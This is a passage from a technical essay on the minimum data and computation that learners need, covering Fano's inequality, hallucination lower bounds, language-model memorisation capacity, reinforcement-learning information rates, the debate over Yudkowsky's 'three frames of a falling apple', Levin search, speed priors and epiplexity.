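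They use this idea to explain scaling laws, the regular decrease in a model's loss as its size and training data grow. Their source is a network with infinitely many hidden units, and their learner uses Bayesian inference with a prior that covers only networks of a fixed finite width. A wider network can match the source more closely, and more examples let the learner estimate it better. Computation limits both, because the compute needed for training is roughly the number of parameters P times the number of examples n.

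A simplified version shows how to divide the budget. Suppose the excess loss is a/P + b/n for constants a and b. If P × n is fixed, the loss is smallest when P/n = a/b, so the number of parameters P and the number of examples n should grow in proportion. If the budget grows 100-fold, each should grow tenfold. Jeon and Van Roy derive the same rule for their source, up to logarithmic factors, and it agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 in experiments with language models.

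This agreement supports the idea that language models are too small for their source, but it does not show that their training is close to Bayes-optimal. In the simplified formula, a training method that needed 100 times as much data for the same result would have a value of b 100 times larger. Its best ratio of examples to parameters would change, but examples and parameters would still grow in proportion. To work out from the ratio how much data a better learner could save, we would need the values of a and b for an optimal learner, which nobody knows for human language.

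## The fewest examples that any learner could need

It is possible to prove that some amount of data is too little without knowing what the optimal learner would do with it. Suppose the truth is one of 2^B equally likely possibilities, and each example can take at most 2^b different values. Then n examples can form at most 2^(bn) different data sets. A learner gives one answer for each data set, so its chance of naming the right possibility is at most

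2^(bn) / 2^B.

To be certain of the answer, it therefore needs

n ≥ B/b.

The counting limit is B/b examples, where B is the number of bits needed to identify the rule and b is the most bits one example can supply. For the 1,024 yes-or-no rules, B is 10 and b is 1, so a learner needs at least ten labels. Each missing bit halves the best possible chance of success, so a learner that is ten bits short succeeds at best about once in a thousand attempts. Guessing at random cannot improve on this, because a randomized learner's success rate is an average of the success rates of learners that don't use randomness.

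The limit depends on what counts as an example. A rule of 1,000 bits takes at least 1,000 yes-or-no labels to identify, but 100 labels could be enough if each were one of 1,024 categories. Only the part of an example that depends on which rule is true counts towards b. A photograph chosen at random to be labelled may take up millions of bits, but it adds nothing to b because it would be the same whichever rule was true.

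The limit also applies only to identifying the truth exactly. A learner estimating a threshold that was 1,000 random digits long needed about 300 examples to reach a 1 per cent error rate. By then it had learned only the first few digits, and the rest hardly affected its predictions.

### Allowing for errors and noise

Fano's inequality extends the counting limit to learners that may fail and to examples that carry less information than their length suggests. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest tool for proofs of this kind and arguably still the most versatile. Let V be the truth, drawn from M equally likely possibilities, and let V̂ be the learner's answer. Then

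P(V̂ ≠ V) ≥ 1 − (I(V; V̂) + 1) / log₂ M,

where I(V; V̂) is the mutual information in bits. The denominator is the learner's initial uncertainty, and I(V; V̂) is how much of that uncertainty its answer removes.

Two further facts turn this into a number of examples. Processing data cannot create information, so the answer reveals no more about V than the examples do. And if the examples are independent once V is fixed, together they reveal at most the sum of what each reveals alone. If each reveals at most b bits and the learner may fail with probability δ, then

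n ≥ ((1 − δ)B − 1) / b.

For a 1,000-bit rule, perfect labels and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this gives a minimum of 949 examples, slightly fewer than counting does. It improves on counting because b can be the information an example actually carries. If a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, each label carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 1,790.

The difference is greatest for the 1,024 rules that each say "yes" to a single input. Counting gives a lower bound of nine labels for an even chance of finding the true rule. But nearly every label is a "no" that the learner expected, so at first a label carries only about a hundredth of a bit on average. Fano's inequality shows that an even chance requires at least four bits, which take about 370 labels to collect, and the true minimum is 511 labels.

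Many scientific quantities can take any value, so no finite amount of data identifies them exactly. For these, Scarlett and Cevher choose a finite set of values that are far enough apart for any good estimate to distinguish them, then apply Fano's inequality to that set. Their running example is a list of numbers with at most one nonzero entry.

Suppose the list gives the effects of 1,000 genes on some trait, and only one gene matters. Each experiment switches every gene on or off and measures the trait once, with random noise. One setting of the gene that matters raises the trait a fixed amount above its average, and the other lowers it by the same amount. With 1,000 genes and two possible directions, there are 2,000 possibilities, or about 11 bits. If the fixed amount equals the standard deviation of the noise, each experiment yields at most half a bit. Any method then needs at least 19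 experiments to find the gene and its direction with 95 per cent reliability, even if it uses earlier results to plan each experiment. If the effect is a tenth as large, the minimum is about 1,300. A more precise instrument would reduce these numbers, but more computing power would not.

### The hardest source in a family

The counting limit and Fano's inequality both assume that the possibilities are equally likely. The redundancy-capacity theorem needs no prior, because it concerns the source on which a learner does worst. In Jeon and Van Roy's version, the smallest worst-case regret equals the largest mutual information between the source and the data under any prior. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity because they treat the data as a noisy transmission of the source. According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), Gallager and Ryabko proved the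 classical result.

The theorem's lower bound is easy to prove. For any prior, the Bayes mixture has the lowest average regret of any learner, and that regret equals the mutual information between the source and the data. A learner's worst-case regret is at least as high as its average, so every prior gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the prior with the most mutual information gives the strongest one. The other half of the theorem shows that some learner achieves this bound, so it is tight.

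The theorem can also give a minimum number of examples. A learner needs about 5,900 tosses of a coin to keep its average excess loss to at most 0.001 bits per toss whatever the coin's bias, because the capacity for that many tosses is about 5.9 bits, or 0.001 bits per toss.

*Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) cites a theorem by Merhav and Feder that is stronger than the worst-case bound. It implies that no code can do much better than the worst-case optimum on most sources, where "most" is measured by the prior that achieves the capacity. For deterministic sources that each produce a different sequence, this follows from the earlier counting argument for why most records of coin tosses are incompressible.

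One can prove a lower bound for a new family by finding a large set of sources that n examples can tell apart. *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets* uses grids of parameter values for this. If the data reliably distinguish all the points on a grid, the capacity is close to the logarithm of the number of points. For a coin, n tosses can distinguish roughly √n biases, so the capacity is again about ½ log n bits per smooth parameter.

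### A million birthdays

These limits are highest for arbitrary facts, which cannot be predicted from one another. Suppose a learner has to know the birthdays of a million people, each equally likely to fall on any of 365 days. One birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so the whole list takes about 8.5 million bits. If each example gives one person's birthday, it supplies about 8.5 bits, so the learner needs a million examples.

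The learner needs even more statements if each one is about a randomly chosen person, because some people come up repeatedly. The table's figures are for this case, with a learner that guesses when it has no information.

| Statements read | People never mentioned | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 9.8% |
| 1 million | 36.8% | 63.3% |
| 2 million | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 4.6 million | 1.0% | 99.0% |

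Solomonoff induction could not beat these scores on average, and neither could a learner that knew everything else about the world.

Unlike the people's birthdays, the days of the week for a million consecutive dates follow a simple rule. Listing them would take 2.8 million bits if they were arbitrary, but a short program for the calendar prints them all. A learner that knows how the calendar works needs one example to fix the starting day. A learner that knew only that the calendar was one of 2^1000 equally likely rules would need at least 357 examples, and a longer list of dates would not raise that minimum.

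A better learning algorithm can therefore learn rules from much less data, but it still needs almost as much data to learn arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If the learner could look up these facts in a database, or on the background tape of Ebtekar and colleagues, it would need no examples of its own, but someone must have recorded the birthdays first. Most real facts lie between rules and arbitrary facts. For example, someone who knows a person's country can guess their native language more easily than their birthday, so the language takes fewer bits to supply.

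### Errors on facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns the limit for arbitrary facts into a lower bound on a language model's errors. The paper assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the other answers. Each training example gives either the correct answer to a question or "I don't know". The bound depends on the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples that answer a question no other example answers.

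The fraction of statements about facts seen only once estimates how much the learner has not seen. In the birthday example, after a million statements, 36.8 per cent of the statements are about a person mentioned only once, and 36.8 per cent of the people have not been mentioned. Alan Turing discovered this relationship, which holds approximately even when some facts are much more common than others.

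For birthdays, there are 364 wrong answers to each question. With at least 99 per cent probability, the trained model's error rate is then at least

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ (delta) measures miscalibration. To find δ, take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364, and compare how often the model produces such answers with how often they occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its log loss.

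Kalai and colleagues give the example of a singleton rate of 20 per cent. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.9 per cent. They also describe an efficient algorithm whose error rate is at most 20.0 per cent in this case, so the two bounds are close. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7 per cent because the formula's third term is much larger.

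The bound applies to calibrated models, so it does not make false answers inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it still cannot supply the missing birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist after further training partly because tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The bound also implies little about facts that recur. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier form of the theorem, notes that few titles of published articles are likely to be missing from the training data, so statistics alone do not force a model to invent them. *Innovation* (2026) finds that one version of the earlier bound guarantees nothing for a large enough training corpus without an added assumption about the regularity of the probabilities. In the experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*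 (2025), the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, so the paper treats the theorem as a qualitative guide.

### Room to store the facts

A learner also needs enough capacity to store 8.5 million bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits and no pattern to learn. After training, they calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the sequences with the model's help, and counted that reduction as memorised information. As they enlarged the data set, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

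At that rate, a model needs about 2.4 million parameters to store the million birthdays. Other experiments give lower capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts, which would require 4.3 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits with random labels and a different family of models, which would require about 11 million. Capacity therefore depends on the model and the type of data. It also depends on training, and Morris and colleagues note that their figure is only a lower bound because training may miss better solutions.

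Doubling the number of binary digits in each parameter from 16 to 32 raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra digits evidently did not store data.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full. With more data, they rely increasingly on patterns shared between passages, and their predictions on new text improve. This fits the difference between birthdays and weekdays, since one rule can replace many separately stored facts.

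### Information per token and per episode

The minimum number of examples also depends on how much information the training method delivers. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits for a learner that knows how common each token is. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can already predict the next token fairly well from context.

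A reinforcement-learning episode may produce thousands of tokens before the model receives a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. For an episode of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, and Ord thinks frontier tasks may need more than a million tokens per episode. He concludes that the switch to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

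A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 or 99 per cent, the result is so predictable that it provides just 0.08 bits on average. By the counting limit, choosing between 2^1000 equally likely strategies takes at least 1,000 episodes at a 50 per cent success rate and at least about 12,400 at 1 per cent. With a million tokens per episode, the minimum is one billion tokens in the first case and about 12 billion in the second.

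Ord estimates that a model receives about 3 bits of information per token in pretraining. He checks this against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about 10^12 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens. He counts about 30 bits per parameter, which also gives 3 bits of storage per token. But 30 bits is roughly the size of a parameter on disk. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the model could retain only about 0.36 bits per token, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. Pretraining would still deliver far more information than reinforcement learning on long tasks.

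The same figures give a rough minimum for the number of tokens needed to fill a model with information. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits. Supplying those bits at 3 per token would take at least 10 billion tokens, about 1/1,500 of the number used. This is not necessarily the minimum for the model's abilities, because another learner might acquire them with fewer bits or from more informative text. The calculation also doesn't show that 10 billion tokens would be enough.

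Ord lists reasons the comparison may matter less than it seems. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and knowing whether a plan worked may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. A pretrained model also starts with most of what it needs. If it has narrowed the promising strategies down to 1,024, ten informative episodes could in principle be enough to pick one.

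The one-bit limit also assumes that the environment returns only the result. A system that runs a program receives error messages and output as well, and a learner that used them could gain many more bits from one episode. For such tasks, Ord's figure is a limit only on learning from the reward.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky famously claimed that an ideal learner would need very little data. In the story, a civilisation of very clever people receives a picture of about 4.2 million bits from another universe every ten years, and by the third picture they have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple and would be directly considering it as a hypothesis, though perhaps a less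 probable one than Newtonian mechanics.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and data uncorrelated with a quantity reveal nothing about it. He argues that this limit is far above anything people achieve.

The computational physicist titotal takes the claim to mean that the frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable and general relativity reasonably probable. He accepts that a superintelligence could infer three-dimensional objects from two frames, and constant acceleration from a few more. But the frames would not show that masses attract each other. By his estimate, the pull between two apples half a metre apart is about ten billion times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. The camera could instead be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with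 a constant force. To explain the fall by Newtonian gravity, the learner has to assume an object outside the picture about 10^25 times as massive as an apple.

Defenders of the claim reply that the size of the images should be compared with the size of the theory. Three uncompressed frames of 1,280 × 720 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contain 66 million bits. One estimate puts the laws of general relativity at less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). The frames therefore contain thousands of times as many bits as the counting limit requires. Meeting that limit is necessary, but it does not show that the frames are enough.

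To find out what the frames can establish, we have to compare theories. Under a prior based on description length, the posterior odds of theory A against theory B are 2^D to 1, where

D = (bits to state B − bits to state A) + (bits to encode the data using B − bits to encode the data using A).

The first bracket comes from the prior and the second from the evidence. The following made-up figures show how the comparison works. Every explanation except the first needs a million bits to describe the camera, the light and the objects in the scene.

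| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits to encode the frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels without any pattern | 100 | 66,000,000 | 66,000,100 |
| Constant downward acceleration | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 21,000,000 |
| Newtonian gravity | 1,000,500 | 20,000,000 | 21,000,500 |
| General relativity | 1,001,000 | 20,000,000 | 21,001,000 |

The frames give overwhelming evidence against the first explanation, which is 45 million bits worse than constant acceleration, but no evidence for choosing between the last three. Over a few hundredths of a second, Newtonian gravity and general relativity predict positions for the apple that differ by less than the width of an atom, and each pixel covers about a millimetre. With these figures, the odds of general relativity against Newtonian gravity start at 1 to 2^500 and stay there after the third frame.

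If Yudkowsky's claim means only that general relativity is under consideration, it is true of Solomonoff induction even before the first frame, because the mixture includes every computable theory from the start. A system with limited computing power would first have to find the theory among a vast number of others.

For the theory to be favoured over a particular rival, the evidence has to outweigh any difference in length. This can happen quickly if the predictions differ. A saving of only 0.001 bits per pixel adds up to about 920 bits in one frame, more than enough to overcome a 500-bit disadvantage. Identifying the theory requires it to outweigh all its rivals combined. If 1,024 equally likely theories predict the same pixels, the mutual information between theory and data is zero, and Fano's inequality gives an error rate of at least 90 per cent for any number of frames. (The exact rate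 is 1,023 in 1,024.)

Some defenders dispute the prior, arguing that a mind fluent in the geometry of curved space might need no more bits to state general relativity than Newtonian gravity. The two would then be about equally probable before any data. This is possible, because switching languages can easily change the length of a description by hundreds of bits. But the frames would have contributed nothing to this result, and constant acceleration would probably still have a shorter description than either theory.

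Defenders also point to indirect evidence. The colours of sunlight depend partly on atomic physics, and a world governed only by Newton's laws might not contain stable atoms, apples or cameras. A superintelligence might use such clues to rule out many simple worlds. titotal answers that the apple and the grass in his own essay are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. A defender can reply that the people who made the graphics live in a world with atoms. Nobody has shown that a webcam image contains enough of these clues to favour general relativity, so the claim is unsupported except in the weak sense that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses under consideration.

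Scientists chose between theories of gravity by measuring things that the theories predicted differently. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls with a delicate balance. Support for general relativity came from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and from the bending of starlight near the Sun. A few such measurements contain far fewer bits than a video of an apple but are much better evidence about gravity.

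For some questions, additional data eventually stops helping, even if it is well chosen. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every day. Forecasting one more day with the same accuracy then takes one more bit of precision in the initial measurement. If the only way to gain precision is to average independent measurements, each extra day takes four times as many, and ten extra days take about a million times as many. Quantum uncertainty eventually prevents any further gain in precision. A learner could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, such as how often it rains in April, but no number of past examples would let it predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

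## What it costs to compute a sample-efficient prediction

A learner can have enough data to determine an answer but be unable to compute it. The guarantees for Solomonoff induction and Bayes mixtures cover the amount of data needed but not the computation. A learner with a time limit could never learn to predict some sources, even though about a hundred bits of data would identify them in principle.

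### Why no program can run Solomonoff induction

M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, so computing it exactly requires knowing which programs those are. A program might print x, search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers, and print 1 if it finds a counterexample. Its weight belongs in M(x1) only if the conjecture is false. Deciding such questions for every program is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. Ebtekar and colleagues give this as the reason Solomonoff induction is not computable.

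Putnam's argument uses a program that contradicts a predictor at every step. It leads to the same conclusion and also applies to any program that might replace Solomonoff induction. Laplace's rule, for example, starts by giving a 1 a probability of 1/2. If the rule guesses 1 in a tie, the contradicting program makes the first symbol a 0. The rule then gives a 1 a probability of 1/3 and guesses 0, so the program makes the next symbol a 1. That restores the tie, so the sequence continues as 010101... and the rule is always wrong. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the same procedure would produce another sequence on which that predictor is always wrong.

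Suppose an algorithm could calculate the predictions of normalised M to within one percentage point. A program could then run the algorithm and always print the symbol with the lower estimated probability. M would give each printed symbol a probability of at most 51 per cent, so it would lose at least 0.97 bits per symbol, or 9,700 bits over 10,000 symbols. But if the program is 5,000 bits long, the regret bound limits M's total loss to about 5,000 bits. Therefore no algorithm can calculate M's predictions even to within one percentage point.

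The program that prints the contrary sequence has to run the predictor at every step, so it is slower than the predictor. The contrary sequence therefore doesn't rule out a slow predictor that learns every sequence produced by faster programs. Solomonoff saw the problem in 1964 and, according to *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), proposed counting only programs that finish within a time limit.

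### Levin search

Levin search tries all programs without getting stuck on one that never stops. It suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. In its i-th phase, it runs each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps.

| Program length | Steps in phase 10 | Steps in phase 20 | Steps in phase 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 32,768 | 33.6 million |
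| 10 bits | 1 | 1,024 | 1.05 million |
| 20 bits | none | 1 | 1,024 |
| 30 bits | none | none | 1 |

Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, because the fractions 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1, as they do for codewords. A program of ℓ bits that solves the problem in t steps finishes by about phase ℓ + log₂ t. Up to a small factor, the whole search therefore takes

2^ℓ × t steps.

Achille and Soatto (2025) stress in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that the slowdown depends on the length of the best program, not on the problem it solves. One search procedure is therefore as fast as any specialised method, up to a constant factor.

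For a 100-bit program, the constant factor in Levin search is 2^100, or about 10^30. Suppose the program needs a million steps and the computer performs 10^18 steps a second. Running the program directly would take a trillionth of a second, but Levin search would take about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is also very short, about the length of a 12-letter word in plain text. For a 1,000-bit program, the factor is about 10^301.

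Levin search also needs a way to recognise the right answer. In sequence prediction, we can check that a program prints the past data, but not that it will print the next symbol correctly. Solomonoff induction deals with this by averaging over all the programs that fit the data. Prediction with a speed prior does the same but gives slow programs less weight.

### Speed priors and what they give up

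Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) introduce a variant that gives a program of ℓ bits the weight

2^(−ℓ) / t,

where t is the number of steps it takes to print the data so far. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 20-bit program that takes 2^30 steps (about a billion) gets a weight of 2^(−50), and a 40-bit program that takes 32 steps gets 2^(−45). The faster program counts 32 times as much, although Solomonoff induction would give it about a millionth of the other's weight. Schmidhuber's prior is roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t, which penalises length more heavily and favours the shorter program in this example.

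The mixture inequality shows how much prediction suffers. Suppose a program of ℓ bits takes n² steps to print the first n symbols of a sequence. Its weight is then 2^(−ℓ)/n², so the total loss of a learner with Filan and colleagues' prior is at most

ℓ + 2 log₂ n bits.

For a 1,000-bit program and a million symbols, this bound is 1,040 bits, 40 more than the bound for Solomonoff induction. The learner makes at most 1,040 wrong guesses. Over a trillion symbols, that maximum rises to 1,080.

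Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random sources. It requires that an algorithm can estimate the source's probabilities, at least up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the sequence. If a predictor that knows the source is expected to make L errors, the learner makes at most

2D + 2√(LD)

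more, where D grows no faster than log n. This is close to Hutter's bound for Solomonoff induction, except that the corresponding quantity there stays fixed as n grows.

The speed prior loses the guarantee for slow sources. If printing n symbols takes 2^n steps, the bound becomes ℓ + n bits, which allows a wrong guess on every symbol. Filan and colleagues also show that the strings no program can print within t steps have a combined prior probability of at most 1/t. A learner with this prior would start out nearly certain that the world is quick to compute. The theorem does not justify that assumption, though it may be sensible for data from physical processes.

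This prior is computable, but computing it is impractical. The best method Filan and colleagues give takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^n) for n symbols. For 20 symbols, that number has more than 300,000 digits. If some program generates the sequence in polynomial time, the method takes only exponential time. Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in general and polynomial time on such a sequence, but nobody knows how well it predicts random sources.

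Putnam's argument shows that no algorithm can, in general, compute the predictions of Filan and colleagues' prior in polynomial time. If one could, a sequence that contradicts every prediction could also be computed in polynomial time. The learner would then make n errors in n guesses on that sequence, although the bound allows only a number proportional to log n.

### Estimating time-bounded complexity

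The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K^t, is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps. Unlike K, it is computable, because one can run every program up to the length of the string for t steps and see which ones print it. Trying them all takes exponential time, and whether there is a fast way to estimate K^t is closely connected to whether there is a fast way to learn.

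Hirahara and Nanashima prove one direction of this connection. Suppose a fast algorithm could estimate the complexity of any n-bit string, returning at least K and at most K^t plus a term proportional to log n. Then a single polynomial-time algorithm could learn to predict every source that has a short description and runs quickly. For a fixed level of reliability, the number of symbols it needs would be within a constant factor of the minimum for any learner, even one with unlimited time.

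The main obstacle in the proof is computational depth, which is the number of extra bits that a fast explanation of the data needs compared with the shortest explanation of any speed. An older method for predicting continuations takes time exponential in this depth. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the depth of the past data can be about 1,000 bits, so the running time could be around 2^1000. Hirahara and Nanashima divide the past into blocks and treat all earlier blocks as background knowledge, so the algorithm only has to explain the current one. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the length of the source's description limits the depth of the whole sequence. With 1,000 blocks, the average depth per block is therefore about one bit plus a term proportional to log t. A running time exponential in that depth is polynomial in t, which is acceptable.

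The catch is that a fast way to estimate K^t probably doesn't exist, because it would break modern cryptography.

### A generator with a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a source uses a known generator to turn a secret 100-bit seed into a million bits. A Bayes mixture over the 2^100 possible seeds has a total log loss of at most 100 bits, so it makes at most 100 wrong guesses. After 120 bits of output, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a million, and the mixture can predict the remaining 999,880 bits almost perfectly.

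A fast learner makes about 500,000 wrong guesses on the same data. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes every polynomial-time test if and only if no polynomial-time predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance. More data would not help the fast learner, because the generator can keep producing unpredictable output. The sufficiency bound of 100 bits is correct, but only a learner that can search about 10^30 seeds could benefit from it.

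The same example shows why estimating K^t must be hard. The generator and its seed might form a 5,000-bit program that prints the million bits quickly, so their K^t is at most 5,000. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K^t close to one million. Any algorithm that could estimate K^t even roughly could therefore distinguish the generator's output from the coin tosses, which a pseudorandom generator is supposed to prevent.

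Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but much modern encryption depends on them. Hirahara and Nanashima's theorem therefore describes how learning would work if this cryptography failed.

Goldberg and colleagues show that one-way functions also rule out a fast general method for learning from labelled examples. Suppose a fast learner could predict just 55 per cent of new cases correctly for any rule that a small circuit can compute. A pseudorandom function works like a generator but returns a bit for any input on request. If such a function labelled the examples, the learner would get about 5,500 of 10,000 new inputs right. If coin tosses labelled them, it would get about 5,000 right, with a typical deviation of only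 50. The learner would therefore distinguish the function from coin tosses, which no fast algorithm can do if the function is secure.

### Why this does not settle natural data

The argument rules out a fast learner that works for every small circuit, including circuits designed to hide a secret. Goldberg and colleagues note that this is consistent with the practical success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that the algorithms in use can learn unrestricted circuits.

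Many restricted families are easy to learn. A perceptron's weights, for example, must satisfy one linear inequality for each labelled example, and linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time. The same method can learn rules that depend on combinations of inputs if each combination is treated as an additional input. With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 500,000 terms for combinations of up to two inputs and 167 million for up to three. The amount of computation rises steeply with the complexity of the rule, but learning these rules does not require breaking a cryptographic code.

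Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that the next bit from a particular source can be predicted quickly and accurately if and only if a predict-as-you-go code with a time limit on decoding has a length close to the source's entropy. For a million-bit sequence with an entropy of 800,000 bits, coming within 0.01 bits per symbol means a code of at most 810,000 bits. They also construct a single algorithm that predicts a source well whenever any efficient algorithm does, though they acknowledge that it may be too slow for practical use.

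For natural data, the question is how close fast programs can come to the best possible compression. Answering it requires knowing the entropy of the source, which nobody knows for human language. If a model stops improving at one bit per letter, that remaining bit may be random, or it may follow a pattern that takes too long to find. No efficient test can always tell which, as the pseudorandom generator shows. Some text, such as encrypted messages, does contain patterns of the second kind, but the patterns in grammar or physics seem unlikely to be as hard to find as those in a cipher.

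### Buying time with examples

Some problems that are computationally hard with a minimal data set become easy with more data. Suppose the 100-bit seed determines a yes-or-no answer to each of a million questions, and the learner sees the answers to randomly chosen questions. About 120 answers are enough to identify the seed, but only a learner that can search all the seeds can find it. A fast learner can memorise the answers instead. To get 99 per cent of all questions right, it must see the answers to 98 per cent of them and guess the rest, which takes about 3.9 million examples. It uses roughly 33,000 times as much data as the ideal learner but avoids a search through 10^30 seeds.

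The trade between examples and computation also occurs without cryptography. In a sparse parity problem, the label might depend on whether an odd number of ten particular inputs out of 1,000 are ones. About 100 examples determine which ten inputs matter, but there are more than 10^23 sets of ten to check. With slightly more than 1,000 examples and no noise, linear algebra finds the answer in about a billion steps. Sparse parity is nevertheless known to be hard for gradient training. In the committee machine's hard region, the fast algorithm AMP also needs more examples than the optimal student.

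Hirahara and Nanashima's theorems contain a similar trade. Say that the learner's probabilities must be within ε of the correct ones at all but a fraction δ of positions, and that the source takes s bits to describe. For a binary sequence, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their two algorithms need

- s / (ε²δ) symbols, with a running time that is a power of t whose exponent grows as δ shrinks, or
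- s / (ε⁶δ⁵) symbols, with a running time that is a fixed power of t.

For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, these formulas give a million symbols for the slower algorithm and 10^14 for the faster one. Any learner, however slow, needs at least about s/ε² + s/δ symbols, which is 110,000 here. The method of proof may account for part of the 100-million-fold gap between the two algorithms. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether a fast algorithm could need as few symbols as the slower one.

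Hirahara and Nanashima cite work from 2025 proving that learning is NP-hard when the number of examples is limited. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves them.

These examples show that a task can have two minimum amounts of data, one for any learner and a higher one for learners that have to finish in a reasonable time. A forecaster who calculates only the lower one will overestimate how much data better algorithms could save. The overestimate is a factor of 33,000 in the seed example, about 10 in the linear algebra example, and unknown for language.

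### Epiplexity, or how much structure a bounded learner can find

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much a learner with limited computation can get out of its data, which entropy and Kolmogorov complexity do not capture. Among all models that run within a given time limit, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of model and data. The information in that model is the epiplexity of the data, and the bits needed to encode the data using the model are the data's time-bounded entropy. This is the two-part code of minimum description length with a time limit on the model.

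A quick way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network and measure the area under its loss curve above the final loss. If the loss averages 0.5 bits per token above its final value over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses nearly the same calculation to bound the length of a trained model. Finzi and colleagues also have a more rigorous method that adds up the differences between the predictions of a teacher network and a student network.

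| Data | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive code | Falls quickly to a low level | Low | Low |
| Randomly generated access keys | Stays high | Low | High |
| Code for a complex algorithm | Falls gradually | High | Depends on the code |

Pictures of animals have high epiplexity because a network can learn shapes and textures from them. Shuffling the pixels makes the pictures unpredictable and removes nearly all of their epiplexity. The output of a pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed also has low epiplexity for a learner with limited compute, even though a learner with unlimited compute could find the seed and predict every bit.

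Epiplexity can also be much larger than the description of the source. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. A learner with unlimited time needs only the rules, since it can simulate every step. A learner with less time does better if it also knows the patterns that the rules create. A glider, for instance, is a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four generations. To predict where a lone glider will be after 4,000 generations, one can update the whole grid 4,000 times or move the glider 1,000 cells diagonally. The rules imply this shortcut, so it adds almost nothing to the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, but a learner with limited time still has to discover it.

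AlphaZero learned to play board games better than any person by playing against itself, without using human games. The rules and its training method are both easy to describe, so by classical measures its large network contains almost no information beyond that short description. Finzi and colleagues consider these measures clearly inadequate and conclude that computation can create information that is useful to a learner with limited computing power.

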